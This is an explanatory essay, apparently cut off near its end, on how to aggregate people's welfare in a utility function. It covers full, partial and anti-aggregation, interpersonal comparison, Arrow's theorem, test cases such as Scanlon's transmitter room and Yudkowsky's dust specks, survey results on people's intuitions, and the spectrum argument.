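# Conflicting intuitions about adding up welfare, and how to choose a utility function

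## What it means to choose a utility function over people's welfare

In ethics and welfare economics, a utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, and an agent who follows it prefers outcomes with higher numbers. When the agent's choices affect many people, the number has to depend on how well each of them fares, and whoever writes the function must decide how to weigh one person's loss against smaller losses to others. Most people hold judgments about this that are hard to reconcile. They think that many lesser harms can outweigh one greater harm, but also that no number of trivial harms can outweigh a death.

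Suppose an agent can either save one person from death or spare N people another hour of headache. Is there any finite N for which it should relieve the headaches?

Some people answer that a large enough N exists, whether it is a billion or a number with forty digits. They accept full aggregation, the view that enough small harms, however small, can always outweigh one large harm. (Aggregation means combining different people's gains or losses into one overall judgment.) Others answer that no number of headaches is enough, but that a large enough number of people facing paralysis would be. They accept partial aggregation, the view that lesser harms can outweigh a greater one only if they are close enough to it in size. Anti-aggregation is the view that the person with the most at stake comes first, however many people are on the other side, so preventing one person's death takes priority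 even over preventing paralysis in a billion people.

Every utility function commits its designer to one of these answers, even if the designer never considered the question. With everything else held fixed, as N grows, the score for sparing N people some harm smaller than death either eventually passes the score for saving one life or never does. If it passes for every smaller harm, the function aggregates fully. If it passes for some harms, such as paralysis, but not others, such as headaches, the function aggregates partially. If it passes for none, the function is anti-aggregative.

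A utility function can use ordinary numbers without committing us to full aggregation. Any positive amount, added to itself often enough, exceeds any bound, but the function doesn't have to add up people's welfare. For example, it can assign 2 to saving a life and N/(N+1) to sparing N people a headache. The value for headaches then always stays below 1, so no number of them outweighs the life. The odd result is that sparing the first person adds a half and sparing the millionth adds only about a trillionth, though the millionth headache hurts just as much.

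### Welfare and utility

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers disagree about what it consists in (pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, or a list of objective goods such as health and friendship), but a formula needs it as a quantity, so write $W_i(x)$ for the welfare of person $i$ in outcome $x$. A social welfare function is then a utility function whose inputs are the welfare levels of all the people affected:

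$$U(x) = f(W_1(x), W_2(x), \ldots, W_n(x)).$$

The dispute about headaches is largely a dispute about the shape of $f$.

In decision theory, "utility" also means a number derived from an agent's preferences among lotteries, and people who move between the two literatures often confuse the two senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses holidays as an example. Suppose Ana likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. To find out how far Bangkok lies above Amsterdam for her, we offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, and we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, then Bangkok's utility is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that such numbers exist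 whenever an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), and that the agent then ranks lotteries by their expected utility, the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

The 3/4 describes Ana's preferences between gambles. Treating it as a measure of how good Bangkok would be for her requires a further assumption, which can be false. If she dislikes risk itself, she may insist on a 3/4 chance of Cardiff before giving up Bangkok, even though Bangkok would give her only half the benefit over Amsterdam that Cardiff would. Or she may want to go to Cardiff for the sake of an aunt who lives there, in which case her preference is not about her own life. The difference between how she gambles and what is good for her matters a good deal for John Harsanyi's theorem, which derives a weighted sum of utilities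 from premises about risk.

### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

A second person, Ben, ranks the three cities as Ana does and is also indifferent at 3/4. There is one ticket to Cardiff and one to Bangkok. Who should get which?

With both people scored at 0, 3/4 and 1, the total is 1.75 either way. But the zero and the unit of each scale were arbitrary. Multiplying Ben's numbers by ten changes nothing about his preferences, but it makes the total 8.5 if Ana gets Cardiff and 10.75 if Ben does. Maximising the sum now means giving Cardiff to Ben, only because the units changed. Ana's scale might run from living hell to a dream come true and Ben's from bad to slightly less bad, and their choices would look the same.

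Suppose somebody does have a common scale, and on it Ana is at −100 in Amsterdam, 50 in Bangkok and 100 in Cardiff, while Ben is at −20, −12.5 and −10. Each still puts Bangkok three quarters of the way up. If Ana gets Cardiff and Ben gets Bangkok, the total is 87.5. If they swap, it is 40, so the sum favours giving Cardiff to Ana. A rule that looks only at the worst-off person favours giving it to Ben, who is worse off than Ana in either case and would have −10 rather than −12.5. The sum depends on the fact that Ana gains twenty times as much as Ben from a switch from Bangkok to Cardiff. It does not depend on Ben being the unhappier of the two, which is the only one of these facts that the worst-off rule uses.

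Economists sort these cases by which changes to the numbers would lose no information. The classification below follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. In it, $a$ is always positive, and a subscript means the constant may differ from person to person.

| Kind of measurement | Changes that lose no information | A statement it makes meaningful |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, no comparison between people | Any order-preserving change, separately for each person | Ana is better off in Cardiff than in Bangkok |
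| Cardinal, no comparison between people | $a_iW_i + b_i$ | For Ana, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff |
| Ordinal, comparable levels | Any order-preserving change, the same for everyone | In Bangkok, Ben is worse off than Ana |
| Cardinal, comparable units | $aW_i + b_i$ | Ana gains twenty times as much as Ben from the switch |
| Cardinal, comparable levels and units | $aW_i + b$ | Both of the last two |
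| Ordinal, comparable zero | Any order-preserving change that keeps zero at zero, separately for each person | Ben's welfare is below zero in all three cities |
| Ratio scale, fully comparable | $aW_i$ | All of the above |

An agent that wants to settle the headache case by adding up welfare therefore has to measure different people's losses in the same units, because the answer depends on the ratio between them. If death is a million times as bad for the one person as a headache is for each of the others, then more than a million headaches outweigh the death.

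Such ratios may be impossible to know. Kenneth Arrow, the economist whose work founded modern social choice theory, held in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". How far one agrees with him depends on what one takes welfare to be. If it is a feeling that only the person who has it can observe, comparison is hard to justify. If it is the satisfaction of desires, one could put people on a common scale by setting everyone's most preferred outcome at the top and least preferred at the bottom. But then a person who is content with cheap food counts as no better off than one who needs caviar to be content, which seems unfair to the modest eater. Objective goods such as health or basic resources are easier to compare, but they only partly reflect what people themselves care about.

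Arrow's theorem shows the problem with refusing to compare different people's welfare. He proved that, with three or more alternatives, no method of turning individual rankings into a complete and transitive social ranking can meet four conditions: accept every possible combination of individual rankings, follow everyone's preference when all agree, rank each pair of alternatives only by how people rank that pair, and avoid making one person a dictator. The problem arises because we can learn from rankings that Ana prefers one thing and Ben another, but not who has more at stake. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that cardinal measurement does not help on its own, since Ben's scale can still be stretched independently of Ana's. But the impossibility disappears once levels, units or a zero point can be compared between people, and both the sum of welfare and the worst-off rule satisfy the counterparts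 of all Arrow's conditions.

Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, regard this as the most promising escape from the theorem. The economist Marc Fleurbaey puts more of the blame on the condition about pairs, and points out in *Whither Social Choice?* that no criterion in cost-benefit analysis or the theory of fair allocation satisfies it. He still thinks we need comparisons, but we can construct them from ordinal preferences, for instance by asking what income a person would need, at some reference set of prices, to be as satisfied as they are now. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2020) argues that the claim that comparisons are necessary is false when construed narrowly but holds up well when construed broadly. This matters little for the headache case, because anyone who thinks the dying person has more to lose than a person with a headache has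 already made a fairly confident interpersonal comparison.

### What a ranking must satisfy

Because numbers are ordered, a utility function can represent only some rankings. For a finite set of options, it can represent a ranking if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive. Someone who dislikes all three answers might try to avoid them by rejecting one of these conditions.

Completeness means that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. But a person might reasonably have no view on whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty. Perhaps a death and a vast number of headaches are also incomparable, so that neither is better and they are not equally good. In *Comparing Harms*, the philosopher Alastair Norcross (1997) considers this response on behalf of consequentialists, who hold that the goodness of outcomes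 settles which acts are permissible, and finds that it does not give them what they want. He distinguishes two tests for a permissible act. If an act must be at least as good as every alternative, then saving the life and sparing the headaches both fail, and the agent can do nothing right. If it is enough that no alternative is better, both pass. Neither test requires the agent to save the life, which is what people who balk at the headaches usually believe it should do. An agent that gives up completeness to handle such cases therefore gets no verdict in them. Many decision theorists still accept gaps in a ranking, provided that the gaps could be filled in without contradiction.

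Transitivity means that if A is better than B, it is also better than anything that B is better than. Norcross illustrates the loss of it with a runaway trolley of three cars. If the driver does nothing, one car goes down each of three tracks and all the harms below occur. Three buttons each send the whole trolley down a single track:

- the left track, where one person dies;
- the middle track, where a million people break their legs;
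- the right track, where ten billion people get mild headaches.

Suppose the driver thinks the death is a better outcome than the broken legs, the broken legs a better outcome than the headaches, and the headaches a better outcome than the death. Doing nothing is clearly worst. But every button is worse than some other button, so the driver has no best option, and no option is permissible under either of Norcross's tests.

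Another argument against circular preferences is the money pump. Someone with such preferences will swap A for B, B for C, and then C plus a small fee for A, ending up with A again but less money. The argument assumes that the person takes each trade without looking ahead, so I would not rely on it alone.

Philosophers also dispute transitivity directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry Temkin argues that different considerations can be salient in different comparisons (speed for one pair of cars, safety for the next, beauty for the third), so the results need not be transitive. John Broome replies that transitivity is part of what "better" means, and that if a comparison really changes an option, its description should include the change.

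Continuity requires that, given a bad outcome, a middling one and a good one, some gamble between the bad and the good is exactly as desirable as getting the middling one for certain. So if the bad outcome is death and the good one is only slightly better than the middling one, a small enough risk of death is still worth taking. Many people deny this when asked whether they would risk their life for ten dollars. Yet the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small chance of death.

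An agent that drops continuity can give lives lexical priority over headaches, so that headaches matter only when the options are tied on lives. Its utility is then no longer a single number per outcome, and Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, uses utilities with several dimensions instead. In practice, almost any two real options differ slightly in their risk of death, so without some further device headaches would hardly ever affect the agent's choice. Someone who thinks that no number N of headaches outweighs a death can still keep continuity. An agent that maximises the expected value of the function containing N/(N+1) satisfies it. This agent never accepts a certain death to relieve headaches, but it does accept a small risk of death to relieve one.

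### Better outcomes and right acts

Norcross's own example is harsher than a choice of whom to rescue, because the only way to stop the headaches is to kill an innocent person. A deontologist, someone who thinks certain acts are wrong even when they have the best results, can agree that the world with the death and without the headaches is better and still forbid the killing. A standard consequentialist who ranks the worlds that way has to permit it.

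Deciding which outcome is better is therefore separate from deciding what one ought to do. A utility function determines what an agent should do only if the agent's sole rule is to maximise it. A designer who wants the agent to refuse the killing can either change the ranking of outcomes or keep the ranking and add a prohibition that applies regardless of the scores.

The rescue case involves no killing, but the distinction still matters there because defenders of partial aggregation often state their view as one about duties. Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* describes limited aggregationists (another name for the same camp) as holding that an agent deciding between competing claims to aid is sometimes required and sometimes forbidden to let weaker claims add up against stronger ones. Someone could accept that and also believe that ten billion headaches are worse in total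 than one death. They would still save the life, because nobody with a headache has a complaint comparable to that of the person who would die. This position also makes failures of transitivity less alarming, since what an agent ought to do may depend on which other options are available. It is much harder to see how those options could affect whether one outcome is better than another.

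## The test cases and how people answer them

Most of the argument about adding up harms relies on a few invented cases. The simplest varies only the number of people. In 1977 the philosopher John Taurek imagined having a supply of a life-saving drug. One person needs all of it to survive, and five others need only a fifth of it each. Taurek said he would flip a coin, to give each of the six an even chance of living. He denied that the five deaths add up to a loss that is worse for anyone, because each person would lose only their own life.

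Derek Parfit replied in 1978 that we save the five because we give every person the same weight, and five equal weights add up to more than one. He agreed that no single person suffers the total, but he did not think one person had to suffer it for it to be worse.

Kneer and Viehoff, in *Partial Aggregation*, call this a pure number conflict because all six people stand to lose the same thing. So even someone who always puts the person with the most at stake first can save the five. The harms must also differ in size to distinguish the three views about headaches.

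### Cases with unequal harms

T. M. Scanlon's best-known example comes from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Heavy equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. It has crushed his hand and is giving him painful electric shocks, and rescuers can free him only by switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes. A great many people are watching a World Cup match that will last another hour. Jones's injury will not get worse if the rescuers wait, but the shocks will go on. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many viewers there are.

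Scanlon used the case to illustrate a feature of his contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To test whether someone could reasonably reject a principle, we compare complaints one person at a time. No viewer's complaint about missing fifteen minutes of football comes close to Jones's complaint about an hour of shocks. But this method has no obvious place for the number of people affected, so Scanlon needed a further argument for saving the larger group when the harms are equal. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, quotes his later remark that the treatment of aggregation seemed to him the least satisfactory part of the book.

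In one case, we can save either one person from death or a thousand people from paraplegia. Kneer and Viehoff think we should clearly help the thousand, even though most people consider death the worse harm. This is a problem for anyone who would extend Scanlon's verdict to every difference in the size of the harms. Kneer and Viehoff pair this case with a version of the headache case that uses short, mild migraines, where many philosophers would save the life no matter how many migraines they could prevent instead.

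Norcross used his own headache case to argue that consequentialists should accept that relieving some finite number of headaches would justify killing the innocent person.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used a much larger number in a 2007 blog post. He asked whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for 3↑↑↑3 people each to get a barely noticeable dust speck in the eye. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 3³, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes. Yudkowsky thinks the specks are worse. The number is meant to be so large that the ratio between the two harms doesn't matter. If a speck has any fixed positive badness that adds up across people, 3↑↑↑3 specks will exceed the torture on any scale one could write down. Someone who rejects this conclusion has to deny either that a speck is bad at all, which is easier to believe of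 a speck than of a headache, or that the badness adds up.

Frances Kamm's sore throat case (1993) involves only three people. A and B both have a lethal illness, and there is enough medicine to save one of them. If we save B, a little will be left over to cure C's sore throat, which would otherwise last a week. Kamm considers the sore throat cure an irrelevant good that should not deprive A of an equal chance of living, so she thinks we may flip a coin.

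An agent that adds up benefits and maximises the expected total saves B in this case and never flips the coin. If saving a life is worth $L$ and curing the sore throat is worth $t > 0$, then saving A is worth $L$, saving B is worth $L + t$, and flipping a coin is worth $L + t/2$, so saving B is best however small $t$ is. The same is true without adding up benefits, as long as the agent scores one outcome higher than the other, because the average of two unequal scores is below the higher one. An agent that flips the coin must either count the fairness of the procedure as part of the outcome or follow some rule besides maximising.

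### Kneer and Viehoff's experiments

Philosophers on every side of this dispute appeal to what most people would say, so it helps to ask people. Kneer and Viehoff describe three experiments in a paper published online by the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* in 2025. They recruited 383 people and kept 324 for analysis. They collected the data from Americans and warn against generalising to other societies.

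The first experiment began with 127 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Only 77 passed the checks for attention and comprehension. They read about four conditions:

- acute appendicitis, which kills within hours or days without treatment;
- a meningioma, a benign growth in the lining of the brain that causes constant and often severe headaches;
- knee damage that rules out sport and aches for about an hour a day;
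- a ganglion cyst, a pea-sized bump on the hand that hurts mildly about once a month.

After rating how bad each condition was, respondents answered questions about Dr Smith, whose hospital can afford one new operating room. In one question, the room could treat either ten appendicitis patients a quarter or a larger number of patients with cysts. Respondents were asked how many cyst patients it would have to treat before Dr Smith should choose them. They could type a number or tick a statement that the doctor should choose the appendicitis patients no matter how high the number was. They answered the same question for all six pairs of conditions. The table shows the share who said that no number was enough.

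| Ten patients with | Against meningiomas | Against knee damage | Against cysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 68% | 82% | 94% |
| Meningioma | – | 56% | 82% |
| Knee damage | – | – | 86% |

Kneer and Viehoff classify 58% of respondents as partial aggregators, who refused some of the six trades and accepted others. Another 39% refused every trade, and 3% refused none.

This is strong evidence that few people aggregate fully, at least when they answer questions of this form. It is weaker evidence for the particular pair of judgments that philosophers have in mind, because the 58% includes people who thought no number of meningiomas could outweigh ten lives but who accepted a trade between two of the lesser conditions. The percentages imply that 25 of the 77 respondents named a number of meningiomas that would outweigh the ten lives, and that 5 named a number of cysts. So at least 20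 people accepted a trade for meningiomas but not for cysts, the combination that matches death against paraplegia and death against headaches. Two people accepted every trade, so at most 23 gave this combination, which puts the share between 26% and 30% of the sample.

The bottom row of the table is also odd. No life is at stake there, yet 86% said that no number of cysts could outweigh ten bad knees. Norcross takes it as fairly uncontroversial that enough mild headaches would outweigh a sprained ankle, and one might have expected people to treat cysts and knees the same way. Perhaps they think the gap between a cyst and a bad knee is too wide. But ticking a box is also easier than thinking of a number, and people who had no idea what number to type could only tick the box.

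For the second experiment, Kneer and Viehoff recruited 115 people through Prolific, a similar service, and kept 109. In their adaptation of Kamm's case, Sally comes to a fork in a jungle path with one dose of antidote. A king cobra has bitten Ms Smith, on the left, and Ms Jones, on the right, and both will die without the antidote. Ms Jones's husband has a mild headache that will pass in half an hour, and Sally has an aspirin. Kneer and Viehoff asked whether Sally should go left, go right, or flip a coin. Of the people who read this version, 55.2% chose the coin. Others read a version in which a mosquito bite will give Mr Jones a mild headache about once a week for the rest of his life unless Sally treats the bite immediately. Only 21.6% of them chose the coin, and 66.7% said she should save Ms Jones.

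In some recent versions of partial aggregation, the two equal claims to life cancel out and the choice depends on the claims that remain, so Sally must save Ms Jones even when the headache is mild. Kneer and Viehoff conclude that anyone who holds such a view has to reject a common intuition, just as full aggregationists do.

The result has held up in a larger sample. *Fair Chances vs. Better Outcomes in Complex Moral Trade-Offs* (2026), a conference abstract, reports that among 309 people who read the snake story, 65.4% chose the coin when the headache was mild and 36.6% when it was chronic. Another 323 people had to send one ambulance to one of two accidents, each with a driver who would otherwise end up paraplegic. When a second person at one accident had a bruised ankle, about half flipped a coin. When that person would lose a finger, about 60% sent the ambulance there. When one of the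 drivers, rather than a second person, would also lose a finger, nearly everybody sent the ambulance to that driver.

A last group of 207 people decided where to shoot down a drone, knowing that five civilians would die in whichever of two buildings they chose. When one building had a beautiful garden, 46% picked a building rather than a coin flip, and 82% did when one was a landmark. Yet more than nine in ten said that the two groups of civilians had equally strong claims. So people will let something other than welfare break a tie between lives. A social welfare function cannot do this unless losing the landmark also makes somebody's life worse.

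Kneer and Viehoff's third experiment tested an explanation based on a proposal by the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. He had proposed that a lesser harm counts against a death only if the person facing the harm is morally allowed to refuse to bear it to save the one who would die. If ordinary people think this way, those who say that no number of lost fingers outweighs a life should also say that you must give up a finger to save a life.

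The 138 respondents first read about a case in which a hospital near a sawmill could either treat many severed fingers or save one patient with a head injury. About two thirds (65.9%) said that no number of fingers would outweigh saving the patient. Everyone then imagined being the only person who could get Jones out of a burning building, and picked the worst harm they would be morally required to suffer to do it. The scale ran from nothing, through a headache, a bruised ankle and a lost finger, up to anything short of death.

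Among the people who had refused to trade a life for fingers, about 41% put the limit on their own sacrifice below a finger, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Another 24% said they would have to accept anything short of death. Kneer and Viehoff conclude that the data do not clearly support the link. That seems right, though the data do not rule one out either. Of those who had been willing to trade a life for fingers, 60.3% put the limit below a finger. This difference is in the direction Voorhoeve would expect (p = 0.03), but the correlation over the whole scale was small (0.16) and just missed significance. Kneer and Viehoff also acknowledge that a survey could not refute Voorhoeve, since his claim is about which sacrifices morality actually requires.

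### How the wording changes the answers

The question also came up in Oregon in 1990, when a commission proposed ranking treatments for Medicaid, the public health programme for the poor, by their cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). One QALY is equivalent to one year in full health. Tooth capping ranked above treatment for otherwise fatal appendicitis. The state abandoned the ranking after a public outcry.

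Voorhoeve (2018), in *Balancing small against large burdens*, considers two explanations. The usual one is that people want extra weight for those who are worse off, and the commission used the wrong weights. A Norwegian committee, for instance, proposed counting a QALY three times as much when it goes to someone with a large health burden as when it goes to someone with a small one. With such weights, enough capped teeth can still take priority over a life. Voorhoeve suspects instead that many people reject the trade at any weight, and he reviewed the earlier surveys to see whether they support this.

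| Survey | Respondents | What they had to say | Lesser harm is small | Lesser harm is serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubel and colleagues, 1996 | 42 university students | How many cures would equal the benefit of saving ten lives | Cysts: 40.5% said no number | Meningiomas: 4.8% said no number |
| Pinto-Prades and Lopez-Nicolas, 1998 | 83 Spanish students | Which programme they would prefer: one for ten newborns, or one for "a very large number", such as 100,000 | Moderate pain: a majority saved the newborns | Worse conditions: a majority treated the many |
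| Damschroder and colleagues, 2007 | 827 people, representative of the US | Whether to cure ten quadriplegics or up to a million others | Paralysis of one foot: 40% always chose the ten | Paraplegia: 7% always chose the ten |

Kneer and Viehoff adapted their four conditions from Ubel's study, so the results are directly comparable. For cysts, 40.5% of people answered "no number" in Ubel's survey and 94% did in theirs. For meningiomas, the share was 4.8% in Ubel's and 68% in theirs. The samples were small and differed in other ways, but the most obvious difference between the studies is the question. Ubel asked how many cures would bring an equal benefit, while Kneer and Viehoff asked what the doctor should choose. Damschroder's team compared the two wordings within one study and found that people were far more likely to answer "no number" when choosing a programme than when comparing benefits.

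Somebody could give both answers without contradicting themselves, since the act with the better outcome need not be the right one. Voorhoeve objects to Ubel's question because it misses people who think that curing the cysts would do more good but would be wrong. The answers about benefit are still more useful for writing a utility function, because the function ranks outcomes. Of Ubel's 42 students, 59.5% named a finite number even for cysts. If that held up in larger samples, it would suggest ranking outcomes by full aggregation and adding a separate rule about what the agent may do. A survey this small cannot settle the matter, and the later studies moved away from the benefit wording.

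The other two surveys also have defects. Pinto-Prades and Lopez-Nicolas suggested an upper limit of 100,000, did not say how healthy the newborns would be, and asked for people's preferences, which might reflect self-interest. They also reported only the majority answers. The smallest harm in Damschroder's survey, a permanently paralysed foot, is not trivial. But her team asked those who chose the quadriplegics over a million others whether any number of people in the world would change their minds, and 59% said no.

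Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) report the most careful survey so far in *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?* They asked a representative sample of 389 people in the UK about a fatal autoimmune disorder, paraplegia and a nail disease that causes minor discomfort. They excluded anyone who did not rank the three in that order of severity. Respondents first chose between programmes that would each cure 100 people. Those who chose to cure the fatal disorder then said how many people the other programme would have to cure for the two to be equally worth choosing. They could also answer that such a number existed but they did not know what it was, which avoids the problem with Kneer and Viehoff's format.

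44% of the sample did not always favour the more severe condition even when the groups were the same size, which surprised the researchers. Of the remaining 56%, one fifth (about 11% of everyone surveyed) gave fully aggregative answers, and more than half (at least 28% of everyone surveyed) gave partially aggregative ones.

The 44% are hard to interpret, because giving equal priority to curing 100 people of a fatal disease and curing 100 people of a nail disease contradicts full, partial and anti-aggregation. Some respondents may believe that everyone in need has the same right to treatment, and others may just not want to choose. Damschroder's results suggest that the answer depends a good deal on how real the choice feels. The share of people who treated unequal conditions as equal was 43% when the question was about benefit, 32% when they judged as detached evaluators, and 21% when they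 made the decision themselves. It fell to 12% when they read a reminder that the other group would go untreated. This answer was more common among people with lower numeracy and people who were outraged by the idea of rationing.

The surveys agree more closely than their headline figures suggest. Voorhoeve calculates that 35.7% of Ubel's students and 19.5% of Damschroder's respondents let many serious harms outweigh a greater one, but no number of smaller harms. The share was 26% to 30% in Kneer and Viehoff's first experiment and at least 28% in the UK. Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden found a similar pattern in a third of respondents to a survey about income. So partial aggregation, in the form philosophers discuss, looks like the view of a sizeable minority. Full aggregation has even fewer supporters than partial aggregation when the question is what someone should choose.

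### Whether people can judge large numbers

Defenders of full aggregation usually reply that the popular answer rests on a mistake. John Broome and Parfit both urged scepticism about intuitions involving very large numbers. Nobody can picture ten billion headaches. When we try, we may imagine something like a crowded stadium and then judge, correctly, that a stadium full of headaches is not as bad as a death.

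Experiments suggest that people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake. In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked what people would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. One group heard that 2,000 birds were at risk, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. Two of them, Paul Slovic and Daniel Västfjäll, think something similar happens with human lives, so that we may feel hardly any difference between saving 87 people and saving 88. They regard this as an error, because the 88th life matters as much as the first.

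However, the error can explain the refusals only if the felt total approaches a ceiling, as N/(N+1) does, and the ceiling is lower than the felt value of ten lives for cysts but higher for meningiomas. Even if each additional cyst feels less important than the one before, the total may have no ceiling. Voorhoeve points out that research on how people sense numbers does not support such a ceiling. Kindergarten children, and members of Amazonian tribes without formal schooling, put 3 halfway along a line from 0 to 10, which suggests a roughly logarithmic scale, and a logarithm grows without limit. By fourth grade, children put 3 about where it belongs, so the effect may not apply to educated adults.

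A logarithmic sense of number could still produce the refusals indirectly. Suppose that the felt badness of N cysts rises by one unit each time N grows tenfold, and that ten deaths feel like forty units. Then 10⁴⁰ cysts would feel as bad as ten deaths. A person with these feelings who is asked about a hospital might well tick "no matter how high the number", because the number of actual patients could never reach 10⁴⁰.

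Two of the findings do not depend on large numbers. In the coin-flip case, Sally's choice involves a single headache, and more than half of the respondents still would not let it decide who lives. The other finding concerns a chronic ailment, described by Luptakova and Voorhoeve, that is so mild it takes away only a thousandth of a QALY per year. Someone who has it from age 20 to 80 loses 0.06 QALYs, while someone who dies at 20 instead of 80 loses 60. Under standard cost-effectiveness analysis, a thousand such ailments balance the death, and under the Norwegian weights three thousand do. People can imagine a thousand people reasonably well, so if they reject the trade at a thousand, they may be wrong about the ratio, but not because the number is too large to imagine.

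Large numbers matter for the claim that no number of mild ailments could be as bad as a death. A person can be certain that a thousand mild ailments, or even a million, are not as bad as a death, yet have no reliable intuition about 3↑↑↑3 of them. That certainty is compatible with full aggregation, provided that a very large number of mild ailments is needed to outweigh a death.

It is unclear whether people would still refuse after reflection. Refusals persist when the questions are worded more carefully, and they are more common when people are asked what someone should choose. Kneer and Viehoff found no correlation between answering "no number" and education, exposure to philosophy, or how much people said they enjoy thinking things through. But these people all answered unfamiliar questions in one sitting. Voorhoeve notes that answers in such surveys are often inconsistent, and he treats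 them as imperfect evidence of what people would believe after reflection.

Norcross argues that the refusal conflicts with other judgments the same people make. Many of us think it is sometimes better to raise a speed limit, although this makes travel more convenient for many people and causes a few deaths. *Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross 1998) gives a tidier version. Most people would agree that one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which would kill five of them on average. Most would also agree that it is better for five million people to run that risk than for five million people to have a headache all day. If both judgments are right and "better" is transitive, one death is better than five million day-long headaches. The argument doesn't depend on whether anyone can imagine five million people. The refusal is one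 of several ordinary judgments that cannot all be true, so anyone who defends it has to say which of the others to give up.

In Voorhoeve's rival explanation, people first compare what each individual has at stake, one against one, and only then let numbers count. We can imagine being the person dying of appendicitis or a person with a cyst, but we cannot imagine being a million people at once. A sceptic could use the same observation against the refusals, since people who can imagine only one person's position at a time will overlook numbers whether or not they matter. Voorhoeve answers that sympathy only rules out claims that are far too weak, and that every additional person with a strong enough claim then counts in full.

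He also suggests a way to tell the two explanations apart. Suppose someone would cure a thousand moderate ailments rather than save one life, and would cure a million minor ailments rather than a thousand moderate ones, but would save the life rather than cure the million minor ailments. A person who compares individuals first could make all three choices, but a person whose sense of large numbers levels off could not, because each option would feel as valuable to them in one comparison as in another. Kneer and Viehoff's six pairs resemble this test, but most of their respondents would not have made all three choices, since 86% refused to let any number of cysts outweigh even the bad knees. With only four conditions, the gaps in severity are wide enough for people to pick one across which they refuse to trade. That would be much harder in a series of harms where each is only slightly milder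 than the last.

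## Testing the answers for consistency with the spectrum argument

Begin with one person who is suffering torture. At each step, make the pain 1% less intense and give it to ten times as many people. After $k$ steps there are $10^k$ victims, each in pain of intensity $0.99^k$, where torture counts as 1. The pain falls to a millionth of its original intensity when

$$0.99^k = 10^{-6}, \quad \text{so} \quad k = \frac{\ln 10^6}{-\ln 0.99} \approx 1374.6,$$

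which means 1,375 steps. Pain that mild is something like a speck of dust in the eye.

| Step | Intensity of the pain | Number of victims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 99% | 10 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 10 billion |
| 100 | 36.6% | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 500 | 0.66% | 10⁵⁰⁰ |
| 1,375 | 0.0001% | 10¹³⁷⁵ |

It seems worse for ten people to suffer pain 99% as intense as torture than for one person to be tortured, and the same seems true of each later step, down to the specks. If every outcome is worse than the one before it, and "worse" is transitive, then the last outcome is worse than the first. Philosophers call this a spectrum argument. Anyone who thinks no number of specks could be as bad as torture has to reject part of it.

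The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, calls the two premises Replacement and Transitivity. Replacement is the claim that making a pain slightly milder and inflicting it on far more people (he says 100,000 times as many) makes things worse. The argument needs only that, for any number of people at one intensity, some larger number at the next intensity down would be worse. It also needs cuts that don't shrink too quickly. If each cut were half as large as the last (1%, then 0.5%, then 0.25%), the pain would never fall below about 98% of torture, however many steps we took.

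Temkin (2014) acknowledges in *Rethinking the Good* that Stuart Rachels devised the first argument of this kind against transitivity in 1993. Temkin's version, from 1996, concerns pain within a single, very long life. Life A contains two years of excruciating torture, life B four years of slightly milder pain, and so on to life Y, which contains some 32 million years of pain no worse than a hangnail. Temkin claimed that any pain is preferable to one that is slightly milder but twice as long, that pains range continuously from torture to a hangnail, and that a lifelong hangnail is preferable to two years of torture, however long the life. *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* describes how Rachels and Temkin took three general claims behind their examples to entail that "better" is not transitive.

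Norcross used a similar chain in 1997 to reach the opposite conclusion. His chain runs from one death through mutilations, broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches, with more victims at each stage. He keeps transitivity and concludes that enough headaches are worse than a death.

Temkin has put both halves of the puzzle to audiences around the world. He asks whether they would prefer one pain or a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long. He also asks them to choose between two very long lives, one with fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of torture, the other with sixteen bites a month and no torture. He estimates that over 95% of people choose the shorter pain, and over 95% choose the extra bite however long the lives are. These are informal estimates from his lectures, but the surveys of ordinary people used only three or four widely spaced conditions,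 so they don't provide better evidence about small steps.

A designer can test a utility function against the series by calculating its score for each of the 1,376 outcomes in order. If the score falls at every step, the function ranks the specks below the torture. If it doesn't, the designer can find the first step where the score stays the same or rises, and consider whether it is believable that this outcome is no worse than the one before it.

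### Accepting the conclusion

Yudkowsky, Norcross and Bentham's Bulldog all accept conclusions of this kind. The number of specks they must accept as balancing the torture depends on how many extra victims make up for a 1% cut in intensity, which the argument leaves open. If badness is simply intensity times the number of people, about 1% more victims are enough, and a million specks balance the torture. If each cut takes 10% more victims, the number of specks rises to about 10⁵⁷, and if it takes twice as many victims, to about 10⁴¹⁴.

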